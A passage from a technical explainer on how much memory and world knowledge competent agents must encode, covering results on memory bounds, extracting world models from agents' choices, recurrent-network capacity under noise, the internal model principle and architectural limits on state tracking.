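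A short window of recent observations can also work well because old observations become less informative when the hidden condition changes. With a switching probability of 2 percent per step, the correlation between the condition now and the condition k steps ago is 0.96ᵏ, which is about 0.13 after 50 steps and under 0.02 after 100. In ForkWorld, the version never changes, but the agent with a window of three observations still had the highest success rate of the agents that weren't told the version. Every move within an arm reveals the version again, so the agent doesn't have to remember it for long. In the modified ForkWorld with a coloured cell, the same window would fail if the corridor were long enough for the colour to drop out of the window before the agent reached the fork. A recurrent network would need to store only one bit, but it would have to keep that bit until the fork.

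### Bits per step

Counting memory states can miss how much less information an agent needs to store when it is allowed some errors. In the worked example of Yamin and colleagues' theorem, the agent can choose wrongly at the bottleneck up to 12.3 percent of the time, yet it still needs two memory states, as many as an agent that never errs. But if the two situations are equally likely, it has to store only about 0.46 bits of information about which one it is in, compared with one bit for the error-free agent. If it could err 40 percent of the time, 0.03 bits would be enough.

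Fox measures memory use by information in this sense, and penalises the agent for each bit that passes from its observations and old memory into its actions and new memory. The agent minimises the sum of this penalty and the ordinary loss from its behaviour. To simplify the problem, Fox treats the memory as part of the outside world, so the agent reads it with one more sensor and writes to it with one more action. An agent with memory then becomes a memoryless agent in a larger world, and the same methods apply to both. As the penalty per bit rises, the agent stores only the facts that most affect its loss.

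The best policy under such a limit can be one that repeats in a cycle. The agent then needs to know where it is in the cycle, and that information also counts toward the limit. Fox also finds that the optimisation has many local optima, because what the agent stores and how it uses that information depend on each other. The robot can't learn to act on what the sign at the start of the corridor showed unless it stores that information, but storing it doesn't help unless the robot acts on it. An optimiser can therefore settle on a policy without memory even when one bit would improve the robot's performance.

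## What competence requires the fixed policy to encode

A robot that can see everything relevant may need no internal state, but its policy still has to suit the building it works in. If "forward" leads to the next room in one building and into a wall in another, a rule that works in the first can fail in the second. The robot's parameters contain what it knows about the effects of its actions before it starts, and several theorems show how much such knowledge good performance requires.

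### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. The theorem proves less than its title suggests. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), it shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of its environment must have a deterministic policy. The policy counts as the model because it assigns an action to each state of the system.

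By this standard, even a constant policy is a model. Suppose a water tank stays at the right level as long as its valve is shut. A valve welded shut regulates the tank perfectly, but it holds no information about what would happen if the valve opened. Nayebi connects this weakness to short-term goals, since a constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fails when a goal requires coordination over several steps.

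### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues require much more than good regulation. Their agent must be able to pursue a large family of goals in a world with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. It sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an estimate, with bounded error, of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, for every s, a and s′.

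Each goal consists of conditions on the state and action that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence requires several conditions to be met in order, and a composite goal joins sequences with "or". In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. The agent's regret is at most δ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability.

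These goals can reveal a probability that the agent never reports. Suppose a door sticks, and a push opens it with probability 0.7. For some number k, the robot's goal is to do either of the following:

- raise its left arm, then push the door 100 times, with at most k pushes opening it;
- raise its right arm, then push the door 100 times, with more than k pushes opening it.

The robot can't influence how many pushes succeed, so the best it can do is use its first action to choose the more likely option. If k is 69, the chance that at most 69 pushes succeed is about 45 percent, so it should raise its right arm. If k is 70, the chance that at most 70 succeed is about 54 percent, so it should raise its left. An observer who tries every k from 0 to 100 will see the robot switch arms at 70, and can estimate that each push succeeds with probability of about 0.7. Repeating this for every state,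 action and outcome produces the whole table.

The observer needs only the robot's first action for each goal. The robot has no history when it chooses that action, so the choice reflects its parameters and not anything it has stored while acting. To pursue the goal, the robot needs only one bit of memory to record that it has raised an arm. It can then keep returning to the door and pushing it.

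A robot with some regret may switch at the wrong k, but not by much. With δ = 0.2, it can only switch at 69, 70 or 71. Even with δ = 0.9, it must switch somewhere from 64 to 76. Richens and colleagues prove a general bound, which for N attempts is

|estimate − P| ≤ √(P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ))).

For the door with δ = 0.2, this gives about 0.05, which is looser than the exact calculation. N attempts correspond to a goal of depth 2N + 1. For any δ below 1, the error approaches zero as N grows. An agent that often fails at very long goals must therefore still encode accurate probabilities if its regret stays within the bound.

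Rare events are an exception. With 100 attempts, an optimal agent responds the same way to an impossible event and to one with a probability of 0.6 percent, because in both cases the most likely number of occurrences is zero and "at most k" is always the better choice. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with some regret or a limited horizon may not need to learn low-probability transitions.

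### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience. The goals offered a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, such as 25 successes or 100 failures in a row. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

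| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Increasing the goal depth beyond about 50 barely reduced the error. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' limited data. With 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 samples is off by about 0.03 on average.

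Every agent had a regret of 1 on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents, but the procedure still worked. Long runs are so unlikely that a small error in an agent's estimate can lead to a very bad choice. If an event has probability 0.3 but the agent estimates 0.27, it will choose a run of 100 failures over a run of 25 successes, although the successes are about 260 times more likely.

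The agents in the experiment already had a world model, an explicit table of probabilities that each learned from its experience and used to plan, so the experiment doesn't test whether competent agents acquire one. The extraction procedure had no access to that table, so the results show that an agent's choices can be enough to recover a model it is known to use.

### Why short-term goals are not enough

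An agent with only one-step goals can be optimal without encoding any transition probability. Suppose a red button turns a lamp on with probability 0.9 and a green button does so with probability 0.6. An agent that wants the lamp on at the next step should press red. It should also press red if the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, so its choice doesn't reveal either probability.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent must achieve its goals immediately after its first action, its policy puts no limit on the probability of any single transition. Any policy for such goals is also optimal in a world where all actions have the same effect, and in such a world a given transition can have any probability from 0 to 1.

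The door goals avoid this problem because raising an arm does nothing except commit the robot to one option, and both options then depend on the same action, pushing the door. The robot therefore has to compare the chance of many openings with the chance of few. With a one-step goal, it would have time only to compare one action with another.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic and can see the state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a regret below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise achieves at least half the best success probability, because the chances of the two options add up to 1, but we can learn nothing about the door from its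 choices. Below that limit, the robot must favour the better option whenever the difference between the two chances is large enough. The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. For the door with 100 attempts and δ = 0.2, the error bound rises from about 0.05 to 0.08.

The extension to hidden states implies that an agent must encode the transition probabilities to do well, even if every state looks the same to it. After its first action, it can move at random. It will eventually make all the required attempts, and since the goals have no deadline, no other policy has a better chance of success. But to choose the right first action, it needs to know the transition probability. Its observations can't tell it this, so the knowledge has to be in its parameters.

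Cifuentes points out that this result depends on the goals being about the true state of the world, which an agent may achieve without being able to tell. If the goals were about observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without encoding any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead recover a model of what the agent will observe. They assume that the world can return to its starting conditions, so an experimenter can recreate a history and query the agent repeatedly at the same point. Accepting any history that leads to a similar belief state, rather than only an exact match, adds a small, bounded error but exponentially reduces the number of samples required.

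Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Written out in full, the two options for the door cover every possible sequence of successes and failures in 100 pushes, more than 10³⁰ in total. A choice between just two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures, is enough to estimate the probability. For an event with probability 0.3, an optimal agent prefers 29 successes in a row to 100 failures in a row, but prefers the 100 failures to 30 successes. Those two choices show that the probability is between 0.297 and 0.302. The error falls roughly in proportion to log N / N, faster than the 1/√N in the original bound.

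The drawback is that an agent almost never achieves these goals. Both runs in the example have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, so an agent that learned only from its successes would get no useful feedback. The theorem still requires the agent to make the right choice, because regret is relative to the best achievable probability of success. The original goals are more realistic in this respect, since the better option always has at least an even chance of success.

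### Average regret

Besides the theorem on memory, Nayebi proves a version for fully observed worlds that limits only the agent's average regret, over all transitions and all values of k. The agent may choose at random. If its average regret is r, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

t/√N + r/c, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ),

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The margin γ is the distance from even odds at which the proof starts to treat a bet as clear. With 100 attempts, an average regret of 0.02 and a margin of 0.25, t is about 1.73 and c is about 0.67. The bound is then 0.173 + 0.03, or about 0.20, leaving out the last term. The margin is only a device in the proof, so we can choose whichever value gives the best bound. Here that is about 0.13, which lowers the bound to 0.18.

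An average error of 0.20 is large for a table of this kind. The probabilities of an action's outcomes add up to 1, so the average entry in a world with S states is 1/S. A table of zeros therefore has an average error of 1/S, or 0.05 for 20 states. Nayebi also gives a sharper bound that depends on the actual probabilities, but its regret term is the same and always exceeds r. With an average regret of 0.02, neither bound can guarantee a lower average error than a table of zeros in a world with 50 or more states, however many attempts the goals involve.

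A better proof could not remove this limitation, because an agent that always bets on "at most k" needs no information about its world and still has an average regret of at most about 1/S. Its regret is this low because most transitions in a large world are rare or impossible. Average regret must therefore be low compared with 1/S before achieving it requires knowledge of the world.

Nayebi shows that a perfect table gives the effects of each action, provided that choosing an action amounts to intervening in the world, but in general the table doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the red and green buttons each turn on the lamp half the time. If the agent presses red and the lamp stays off, the table can't show whether green would have worked, because the same hidden fault might have stopped both buttons, or each might fail independently.

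### How much one goal requires

All these theorems assume an agent that can pursue many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much information an optimal policy for a single goal contains about the world. The goal is to maximise a reward that varies with the state. The agent sees the state and follows a deterministic policy without memory. Before learning the policy, an observer treats all possible tables of transition probabilities as equally likely.

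In a world with n states and m actions, there are mⁿ such policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns a world where one action is best there into a world where the other is, and the observer considers both worlds equally likely. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible worlds. Ties between policies have probability zero, so learning which policy is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is exactly n log₂ m bits of information. The result holds for discounted reward, long-run average reward and total reward over a fixed period, with a minor condition when that period is a single step.

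With 1,000 states and four actions, the policy contains 2,000 bits of information about the world. Writing the policy down also takes exactly 2,000 bits, two for each state's action. The agent needs no internal state, so all of this information is in its fixed rule.

A full transition table has 999 independent probabilities for each of 4,000 combinations of state and action, for a total of 3,996,000 numbers. At eight bits each, they take up about 32 million bits, or 16,000 times as much as the policy. If the current state and action always determined the next state, the table would still need about 40,000 bits, because each of its 4,000 entries would have to name one of 1,000 states.

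The calculation also helps to explain the results on constant policies and short-term goals. A policy that takes the same action in every state also contains 2,000 bits, because learning that it is optimal rules out as many worlds as learning that any other policy is. So does a policy that only maximises the reward at the next step, if the agent may start in any state. These bits specify which action is better in each state, and a policy can contain them without limiting any single probability.

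Harwood and colleagues' theorem applies only to exactly optimal policies, and they leave slightly suboptimal ones to future work. Those policies may need to encode far less. In a typical world drawn from their uniform distribution with 1,000 states, every action leads to a wide spread of next states, so the choice of action matters little. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best policy earns an average of about 0.509 per step, while a policy chosen without any information about the world earns about 0.5. An agent could therefore do without all 2,000 bits and lose less than 2 percent of its reward.

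### Recoverable models and models in use

Whether an agent has a world model depends partly on what the term means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues use the term in this broad sense. In their view, learning a sufficiently general policy is informationally equivalent to learning a world model, because the policy determines the model. They present this as a challenge to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit representations.

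They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how an agent uses the model, or whether the agent plans with it. Harwood and colleagues likewise make no claim about the form a model takes inside the agent.

A lookup table shows how much the two ideas can differ. For the door, the table could list "right arm" for every k from 0 to 69 and "left arm" for every k from 70 to 100. This effectively records the number 70 as a tally, and the extraction procedure only has to count the "right arm" entries. The system can't use that tally to work out what to do for a goal that isn't in the table, though a planner with the recovered probabilities could.

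An agent could perform well on the goals that reveal the model by memorising the answers. The number of goals in the theorem grows doubly exponentially with depth, perhaps too many for any table to cover, but the proof uses only a small subset of them. For the world with 20 states and five actions, 100 attempts per transition would require about 200,000 goals, and a table of that size would easily fit in a computer's memory. Evidence that the agent uses a model therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as its performance on new kinds of goals or its internal workings.

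Researchers who use probes to read the state of the world from a network's activity often then alter that activity to check whether the network behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues object that when a probe needs training, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or the two together. They also argue that requiring an agent to respond consistently to such alterations comes close to assuming that it already has a causal world model.

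Richens and colleagues' own method can miss knowledge that an agent has, because it relies entirely on the agent's choices. A robot might store the right probability for the door but make mistakes when it plans, and it would appear not to know how often the door opens. The method also aims to recover how the world actually works, which may differ from what the agent's model predicts. To recover the agent's model instead, they assume that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model, rather than that the agent performs well in the real world. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model even if it is wrong, but it now assumes that the agent has one.

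## Do the bounds hold for continuous states?

A recurrent network's hidden vector consists of real numbers, so the counts derived for finite automata don't apply to it directly. If no two of N histories are equivalent, an automaton needs N states and a network needs N different vectors. This doesn't set a minimum size for the network, because even one real number can take infinitely many values.

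### Different histories, different memory

In *ALER*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the argument that holds for any kind of memory. In their task, an agent walks along a corridor to a junction. Its first observation is a cue, "left" or "right", which then disappears. On the way, the agent crosses symbols called runes that change which turn is correct. Invert swaps left and right, SkipNext cancels the next rune, and RepeatPrev repeats the last rune that took effect.

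If any sequence of these three runes can occur, the agent has to distinguish ten cases. The correct turn so far is either left or right, and for each turn there are five possibilities for how later runes will act. In three of them, no skip is pending, and RepeatPrev would invert the turn, cause a skip or do nothing. In the other two, a skip is pending, and RepeatPrev would cause a skip or do nothing once it has been used up.

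The proof applies the Myhill–Nerode argument to histories that reach the same position in the corridor. If two histories from different cases left the agent with the same memory, some sequence of later runes would make it turn the wrong way after one of the histories. An agent that always turns correctly must therefore have at least ten possible memory values at that position, whether the values are labels, vectors or anything else. In the experiments, each rune appears at most once per episode, so six values are enough.

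The result also covers agents with noisy memory, provided the noise is independent from step to step and the agent still makes the correct turn with probability 1. If the agent is certain to turn left from some memory value after a given sequence of runes, it can't also be certain to turn right from that value after that sequence. Histories from different cases therefore lead to sets of memory values that don't overlap.

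Such sets can still be very close together. If a deterministic network's vectors after two histories differ only in the twentieth decimal place, the total variation distance between the two outcomes is 1, the maximum. Yamin and colleagues' theorem about bottlenecks and Nayebi's theorem about bets both hold for continuous memory, but a difference too small for any physical network to preserve would be enough to satisfy them.

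Bounds that count memory values can become useless when the state is continuous. Shchendrigin and colleagues also show that an agent with M possible memory values, choosing among K equally likely branches, is right with probability at most M/K. With two values and four branches, the limit is 50 percent. If the memory is a real number with unlimited precision, M is infinite, so the bound sets no limit.

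### A stack in one number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, show how much a single number can hold. They store a stack of binary digits, a list in which only the top item is accessible, as a number q between 0 and 1. They write q in base 4, using the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. The top of the stack comes first after the point, and an empty stack is q = 0. Each operation then takes a simple formula:

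- to add b to the top, replace q with q/4 + (2b + 1)/4;
- to read the top, compute 4q − 2 and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1;
- to remove b from the top, replace q with 4q − (2b + 1).

The table shows how these formulas work in an example.

| Operation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to an empty stack | 0/4 + 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Add 0 | 0.75/4 + 1/4 | 0.4375 |
| Add 1 | 0.4375/4 + 3/4 | 0.859375 |
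| Read the top | 4 × 0.859375 − 2 = 1.4375, clipped | 1 |
| Remove the top | 4 × 0.859375 − 3 | 0.4375 |

In base 4, there is a gap between the values of q for stacks with different top items. If the top item is 0, q is below 1/2, and if it is 1, q is at least 3/4. In ordinary binary, numbers of the form 0.0111… and 0.1000… can be arbitrarily close even though their first digits differ, so no such formula could read the top item reliably.

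Siegelmann and Sontag prove that a recurrent network with rational weights can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, taking about four network steps for each machine step. They replace the machine's tape with two stacks, one holding everything to the left of the head and the other everything to the right. They estimate that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine, however much it writes on its tape.

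Such a network could signal whenever the number of ones in a stream is a perfect square, which no finite automaton can do. It would still need a different memory value for every count, but it would have infinitely many values available.

The construction needs unlimited precision. Two stacks of n items that differ only in the bottom item give values of q that differ by 2/4ⁿ, or about two trillionths for 20 items. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits and each item uses two, so q can hold 26 items.

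Errors also grow as the network removes items to reach older ones. Removing nine items multiplies any error in q by 4⁹, or 262,144, so an error of one millionth becomes about 0.26. That is as wide as the gap between the values of q with a 0 at the top of the stack and those with a 1. The network therefore needs more precision to recover items deeper in the stack.

Constructions of this kind also need unlimited time. As *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) explains, the network reads its whole input before it starts to compute, and then computes for as long as necessary. An agent that must act after every observation can't do this.

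Chung and Siegelmann avoid the need for unlimited precision by giving a network of 54 neurons a memory that adds neurons as it fills up. Each neuron has fixed precision, so an unlimited tape requires unlimited neurons instead of unlimited digits.

### How many states fit

A hidden vector of d numbers with p bits each has at most 2^(dp) states, so 512 numbers with 16 bits each can hold at most 8,192 bits. The network is therefore a very large finite automaton, and every lower bound on an automaton's states applies to it. For example, an agent with this vector that must report the majority among hidden lamps could handle at most 8,192 lamps.

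The constructions used to show what networks can compute also differ in the precision they need. According to *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), one method for building a recurrent network that imitates a deterministic finite automaton needs only constant precision. Networks that can imitate every Turing machine need unbounded precision, because a Turing machine may never halt.

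A network may not be able to use all its stored digits. Suppose noise or rounding errors can shift a state by up to a distance r. Two states that must remain distinguishable then have to be more than 2r apart, or errors could make them coincide. To see how many such states fit, let all of them lie in a ball of radius R in d dimensions, with every pair at least ε apart. Balls of radius ε/2 around the states don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + ε/2. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so

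N × (ε/2)ᵈ ≤ (R + ε/2)ᵈ, and therefore N ≤ (1 + 2R/ε)ᵈ.

With d = 512 and R/ε = 10, the limit is 21⁵¹², or about 2,249 bits, just over a quarter of the 8,192 bits the vector could hold if all of them were usable.

The calculation also works for other measures of distance. If distance means the largest difference in any one number, the ball becomes a cube, and a grid with 21 values for each number, or about 4.4 bits per number, reaches the limit exactly. With straight-line distance, the limit can be far higher than the number of states that fit. If ε = 2R, for example, the formula gives a limit of 2⁵¹² states, but only two fit, on opposite sides of the ball.

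The same formula gives a minimum size for a network. With R/ε = 10, an agent needs at least five numbers to report the majority among 20 hidden lamps, since 21⁴ is below 2²⁰ and 21⁵ is above it. For a million lamps, the minimum is about 228,000. These minimums depend on R/ε, so calculating them requires specifying how much noise the network must tolerate.

The formula also assumes that the hidden vector stays within fixed limits. In a simple recurrent network, each unit stays between −1 and 1, and *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) shows that with bounded precision these networks are equivalent to finite automata. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it stores, and the values in its memory cells can keep growing. Each cell grows by at most 1 per step, so after T steps R is at most proportional to T. The number of bits in each cell therefore grows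 only with log T, as it does for any counter.

Rounding can stop a cell's growth much earlier. In the 16-bit format called half precision, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. A cell that adds 1 for each event therefore stops counting at 2,048, although 16 bits could distinguish 65,536 values.

### How long a bit survives noise

Keeping states apart protects them from a single disturbance, but noise can act at every step. Consider one unit that updates itself by

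x′ = tanh(wx + v),

where v is noise, w is a fixed weight, and the function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

If w = 4 and there is no noise, x settles near either 1 or −1. These values are attractors, meaning the unit returns to them after small disturbances. If x is at least 0.87, it stays at or above 0.87 unless v falls below −2.1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, v falls that low about once in 780 billion steps, so the unit can store one bit for a very long time.

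If w = 0.5, the effect of the unit's starting value fades away. Under the same noise, the distance between two different values of x at least halves at each step, so the dynamics are called contracting. The distance is less than 0.01 after eight steps and less than two millionths after 20. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would hide the difference almost at once, and even without noise, rounding would eventually remove it.

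Finite automata remain relevant to continuous networks because units can have attractors. Maass and Sontag report in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that Maass and Pekka Orponen had earlier shown that a noisy continuous network can recognise only regular languages, the sets of input sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. Noise therefore removes the extra power that unlimited precision provided, but if the noise never exceeds a small enough limit, networks can still recognise all regular languages.

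Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, and in the late 1990s Maass and Sontag proved that it has much worse consequences. They required the network to be right with a probability at least some fixed margin above one half, for inputs of every length. For any such network with any Gaussian noise, there is a number r such that only the last r symbols affect the answer once the input has at least r symbols. Such networks can recognise sequences that end in 0 but not sequences that begin with 0, even though an automaton needs only a few states for either.

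The proof relies on the fact that the noise can take the network from any state to any part of some common region. Each step therefore has a probability of at least c, for some c above zero, of drawing the next state from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the current state. When that happens, the network loses everything it was storing. The total variation distance between the state distributions after two histories therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − c per step. After t steps with the same inputs, it is at most

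(1 − c)ᵗ.

To answer correctly 90 percent of the time after either history, the agent needs a distance of at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The table shows the longest time for which this bound allows the agent to keep one bit.

| Minimum chance of a reset per step, c | Longest time at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22 steps |
| 1 in a million | About 223,000 steps |
| 1 in a trillion | About 223 billion steps |

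The theorem's negative conclusion depends on requiring a single network to retain information forever. Maass and Sontag show how to build, for any fixed number of steps, a network that copies each symbol along a chain of units with any required reliability below 100%. They increase all the weights and thresholds until the noise is very unlikely to change a unit's output. A designer who knows how long an agent will run can therefore make its memory reliable enough.

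Discrete memory has the same weakness. Michael Rabin proved in 1963 that a probabilistic automaton recognises only this same class of languages if every state can lead to every other state in one step. In *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*, Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann later found general conditions under which both kinds of machine recognise only regular languages, or only languages that depend on recent symbols. The limit depends on how far the noise can move the state.

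Training can produce attractors that nobody designed. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added a small amount of noise to recurrent networks during training. The units tended to saturate, moving to the ends of their range, where noise has less effect. The networks' activity then formed clusters that resembled the states of a finite automaton. A finite automaton can do the tasks these networks were trained on, so the result doesn't show that a network trained on a task with continuous quantities would also form such clusters.

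A network on a digital computer usually has no Gaussian noise in its memory unless someone adds it. Rounding is deterministic, so the theorem on Gaussian noise doesn't apply, but the limit of 2^(dp) states does.

### A bound measured in real numbers

Control theory has a lower bound that was developed for continuous systems and doesn't require anyone to count states. Suppose a controller has to keep the water in a tank at a target level, and the tank has a leak. Let x be the shortfall in centimetres, d the rate in centimetres per minute at which the leak lowers the level, and u the rate at which the controller raises it. Then

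ẋ = d − u,

where ẋ is the rate at which the shortfall changes. The controller can measure x but doesn't know d, which is constant.

A proportional controller sets u = kx, where k is a fixed number called the gain. It needs no memory. The level stops changing when kx = d, so the shortfall settles at d/k. If the leak is 0.5 centimetres per minute and k is 0.2, the water stays 2.5 centimetres too low.

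An integrator removes this error. The controller stores a number z, sets u = kx + z, and changes z at the rate mx, where m is another fixed number. The system can rest only when x = 0, because otherwise z would keep changing, and then z must equal d. With k = 0.2 and m = 0.01, starting at the target with z = 0, the shortfall after t minutes is

x = 0.5t e^(−0.1t).

It is about 1.8 centimetres after ten minutes and below 0.1 centimetres after an hour. By then, z is close to the size of the leak, which the controller never measured.

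No memoryless controller can achieve zero error for every leak. When the level is on target, the measurement is the same for every leak d, but the controller must add water at a different rate for each one. Its memory must therefore take a different value for each leak. This is the usual argument that histories requiring different actions need different memory states, applied to a continuous range of histories.

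The internal model principle makes a stronger claim about structure. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* states it roughly as follows: a system that removes the effect of every disturbance in some class must contain a part that can generate those disturbances. An integrator can generate any constant disturbance because z stays constant when the error is zero. In the mid-1970s, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a theorem of this kind for linear systems that keep working when their parameters change slightly.

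Some extra condition is necessary, because a system whose output is always zero would otherwise count as a perfect regulator with no internal model. Wonham (2018) asserts two versions for a very general class of systems. In the first, a controller that acts on the error and removes it completely must have an internal model. In the second, a controller that achieves perfect regulation robustly must act on the error and have an internal model.

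The tank shows why robustness matters. If a second sensor measured the leak, the controller could set u = kx + d and keep the level on target without memory. If that sensor read 1 percent too low, the level would settle 0.01d/k below the target. Adding an integrator would return the error to zero.

The principle's scope is less certain. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) examines Hepburn and Wonham's version for general systems and finds one of its assumptions hard to motivate.

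The principle measures memory by the number of real variables the controller needs. An unknown constant takes one variable. A wave with a known frequency takes two, because the controller must store the wave's size and timing, while the frequency can be a fixed parameter. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) notes that an integrator, by contrast, needs no calibration. Its rule for z is the same whatever constant it has to match.

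An integrator can hold any value, so it has no attractors that pull z back to one of a few values. If the error signal were cut off, noise would make z drift. While the controller is running, any drift changes the water level, and the resulting error corrects z. But if a robot has to remember a sign it saw at the start of a corridor, nothing it sees later will correct a mistake.

If the controller only has to keep the water within some distance of the target, it needs a limited number of values of z. Suppose the leak can be anything from 0 to 1 centimetre per minute, and the shortfall must settle between −0.1 and 0.1 centimetres. With a fixed z, the shortfall settles at (d − z)/k, so each value of z works for a range of leaks 0.2k wide.

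| Gain k, per minute | Values of z needed | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

A high gain can therefore make memory unnecessary, but the controller can't always use one. If it measures the level once a minute and keeps u constant between measurements, a gain above 2 makes it overcorrect by more each time. The gain must stay below 2, so each value of z covers a range less than 0.4 wide, and such a controller needs at least three values of z. More frequent measurements would allow a higher gain and remove that requirement.

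### When the bounds bind

The table compares the bounds on stored bits with what a hidden vector of 512 numbers could hold, which is at most 8,192 bits with exact 16-bit storage and at most 2,249 bits with noisy storage at R/ε = 10. The requirements are exact minimums, except for the 231 bits for a million lamps with errors allowed in close cases, which are enough but may not be necessary.

| Task | Bits | Within 8,192? | Within 2,249? |
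|---|---|---|---|
| Turn correctly after any sequence of the three runes | 3.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Win the flower game with ten targets | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Report the majority among 20 hidden lamps | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Report the majority among a million lamps, with errors allowed in close cases | 231 | Yes | Yes |
| Report the majority among 5,000 lamps | 5,000 | Yes | No |
| Report the majority among a million lamps | 1,000,000 | No | No |

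A network of this size runs out of capacity only when its goal depends on thousands of separate hidden facts, or when noise leaves each number with very few usable values. Most of the small tasks researchers use to test memory need far less than this capacity.

The experiments by Shchendrigin and colleagues confirm that agents can fail even with more than enough memory. They trained eight kinds of network on five combinations of runes that require two to ten memory states, or at most four bits, if the runes can occur in any sequence. Two kinds of network were right at least 99 percent of the time on every combination, while two others were right only 51 to 65 percent of the time on the combinations that require at least four states. A standard LSTM agent reached 100 percent on a combination that requires four states but only 84 percent on one that requires two, so the number of states alone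 doesn't explain its results.

They also tested a corridor that ends in several branches, with a cue that indicates the correct one. With eight branches and no runes, the agent has to carry only three bits to the junction, but none of the eight kinds of network succeeded more than 3 percent of the time, well below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute this to the rewards. Before small penalties for each step, a random guess earns an average of −0.75, while an agent that never chooses a branch loses only 0.20 by the end of the episode, so an agent does better by never choosing until it has learned to use the cue.

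## How network architecture limits the updating of state

A network can have more than enough capacity to store a state and still be unable to update it correctly. Two small tasks illustrate this. In the first, a hidden lamp is initially off, each message is either "switch" or "do nothing", and the agent must report whether the lamp is on. This is called the parity task because the lamp is on when the number of switches is odd. Storing the lamp's state takes one bit. In the second, five objects stand in a row, each message swaps the objects in two places, and the agent must report their order. There are 120 possible orders, so storing the current one takes about 6.9 bits.

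Mathematicians call both tasks word problems, because the agent must combine a sequence of updates into one overall effect. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) points out that working out where a series of actions leads in a Markov decision process is also a word problem. An agent that tracks the effects of its own actions therefore faces the same limits.

### Three ways to carry the past forward

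An ordinary recurrent network, such as an LSTM, replaces its hidden vector h with g(h, x) after each input x, where g is a nonlinear function. If g can represent an automaton's update rule, the network can run that automaton on input sequences of any length. The drawback is that training has to process the sequence one step at a time.

Linear state-space models avoid this by updating a state H with the rule

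H′ = A(x)H + B(x),

where A(x) is a matrix and B(x) an added term, and both can depend on the input. Two such updates in a row are equivalent to a single update of the same form, so hardware can combine many of them in parallel. To keep the cost down, designers restrict A(x). In Mamba, a widely used model of this type, A(x) is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state by its own factor, always between 0 and 1.

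A transformer stores vectors for every past input in a cache, which its attention layers read at each step, rather than compressing its history into a fixed-size vector. The cache grows with the history, but the number of layers is fixed. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so the longest chain of dependent calculations has as many stages as there are layers.

### Parity

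A recurrent network needs only two hidden values to track parity. A linear model can also track it with one number h, if "switch" changes h to −h + 1 and "do nothing" leaves h unchanged. Starting from 0, h then alternates between 1 and 0 with each switch.

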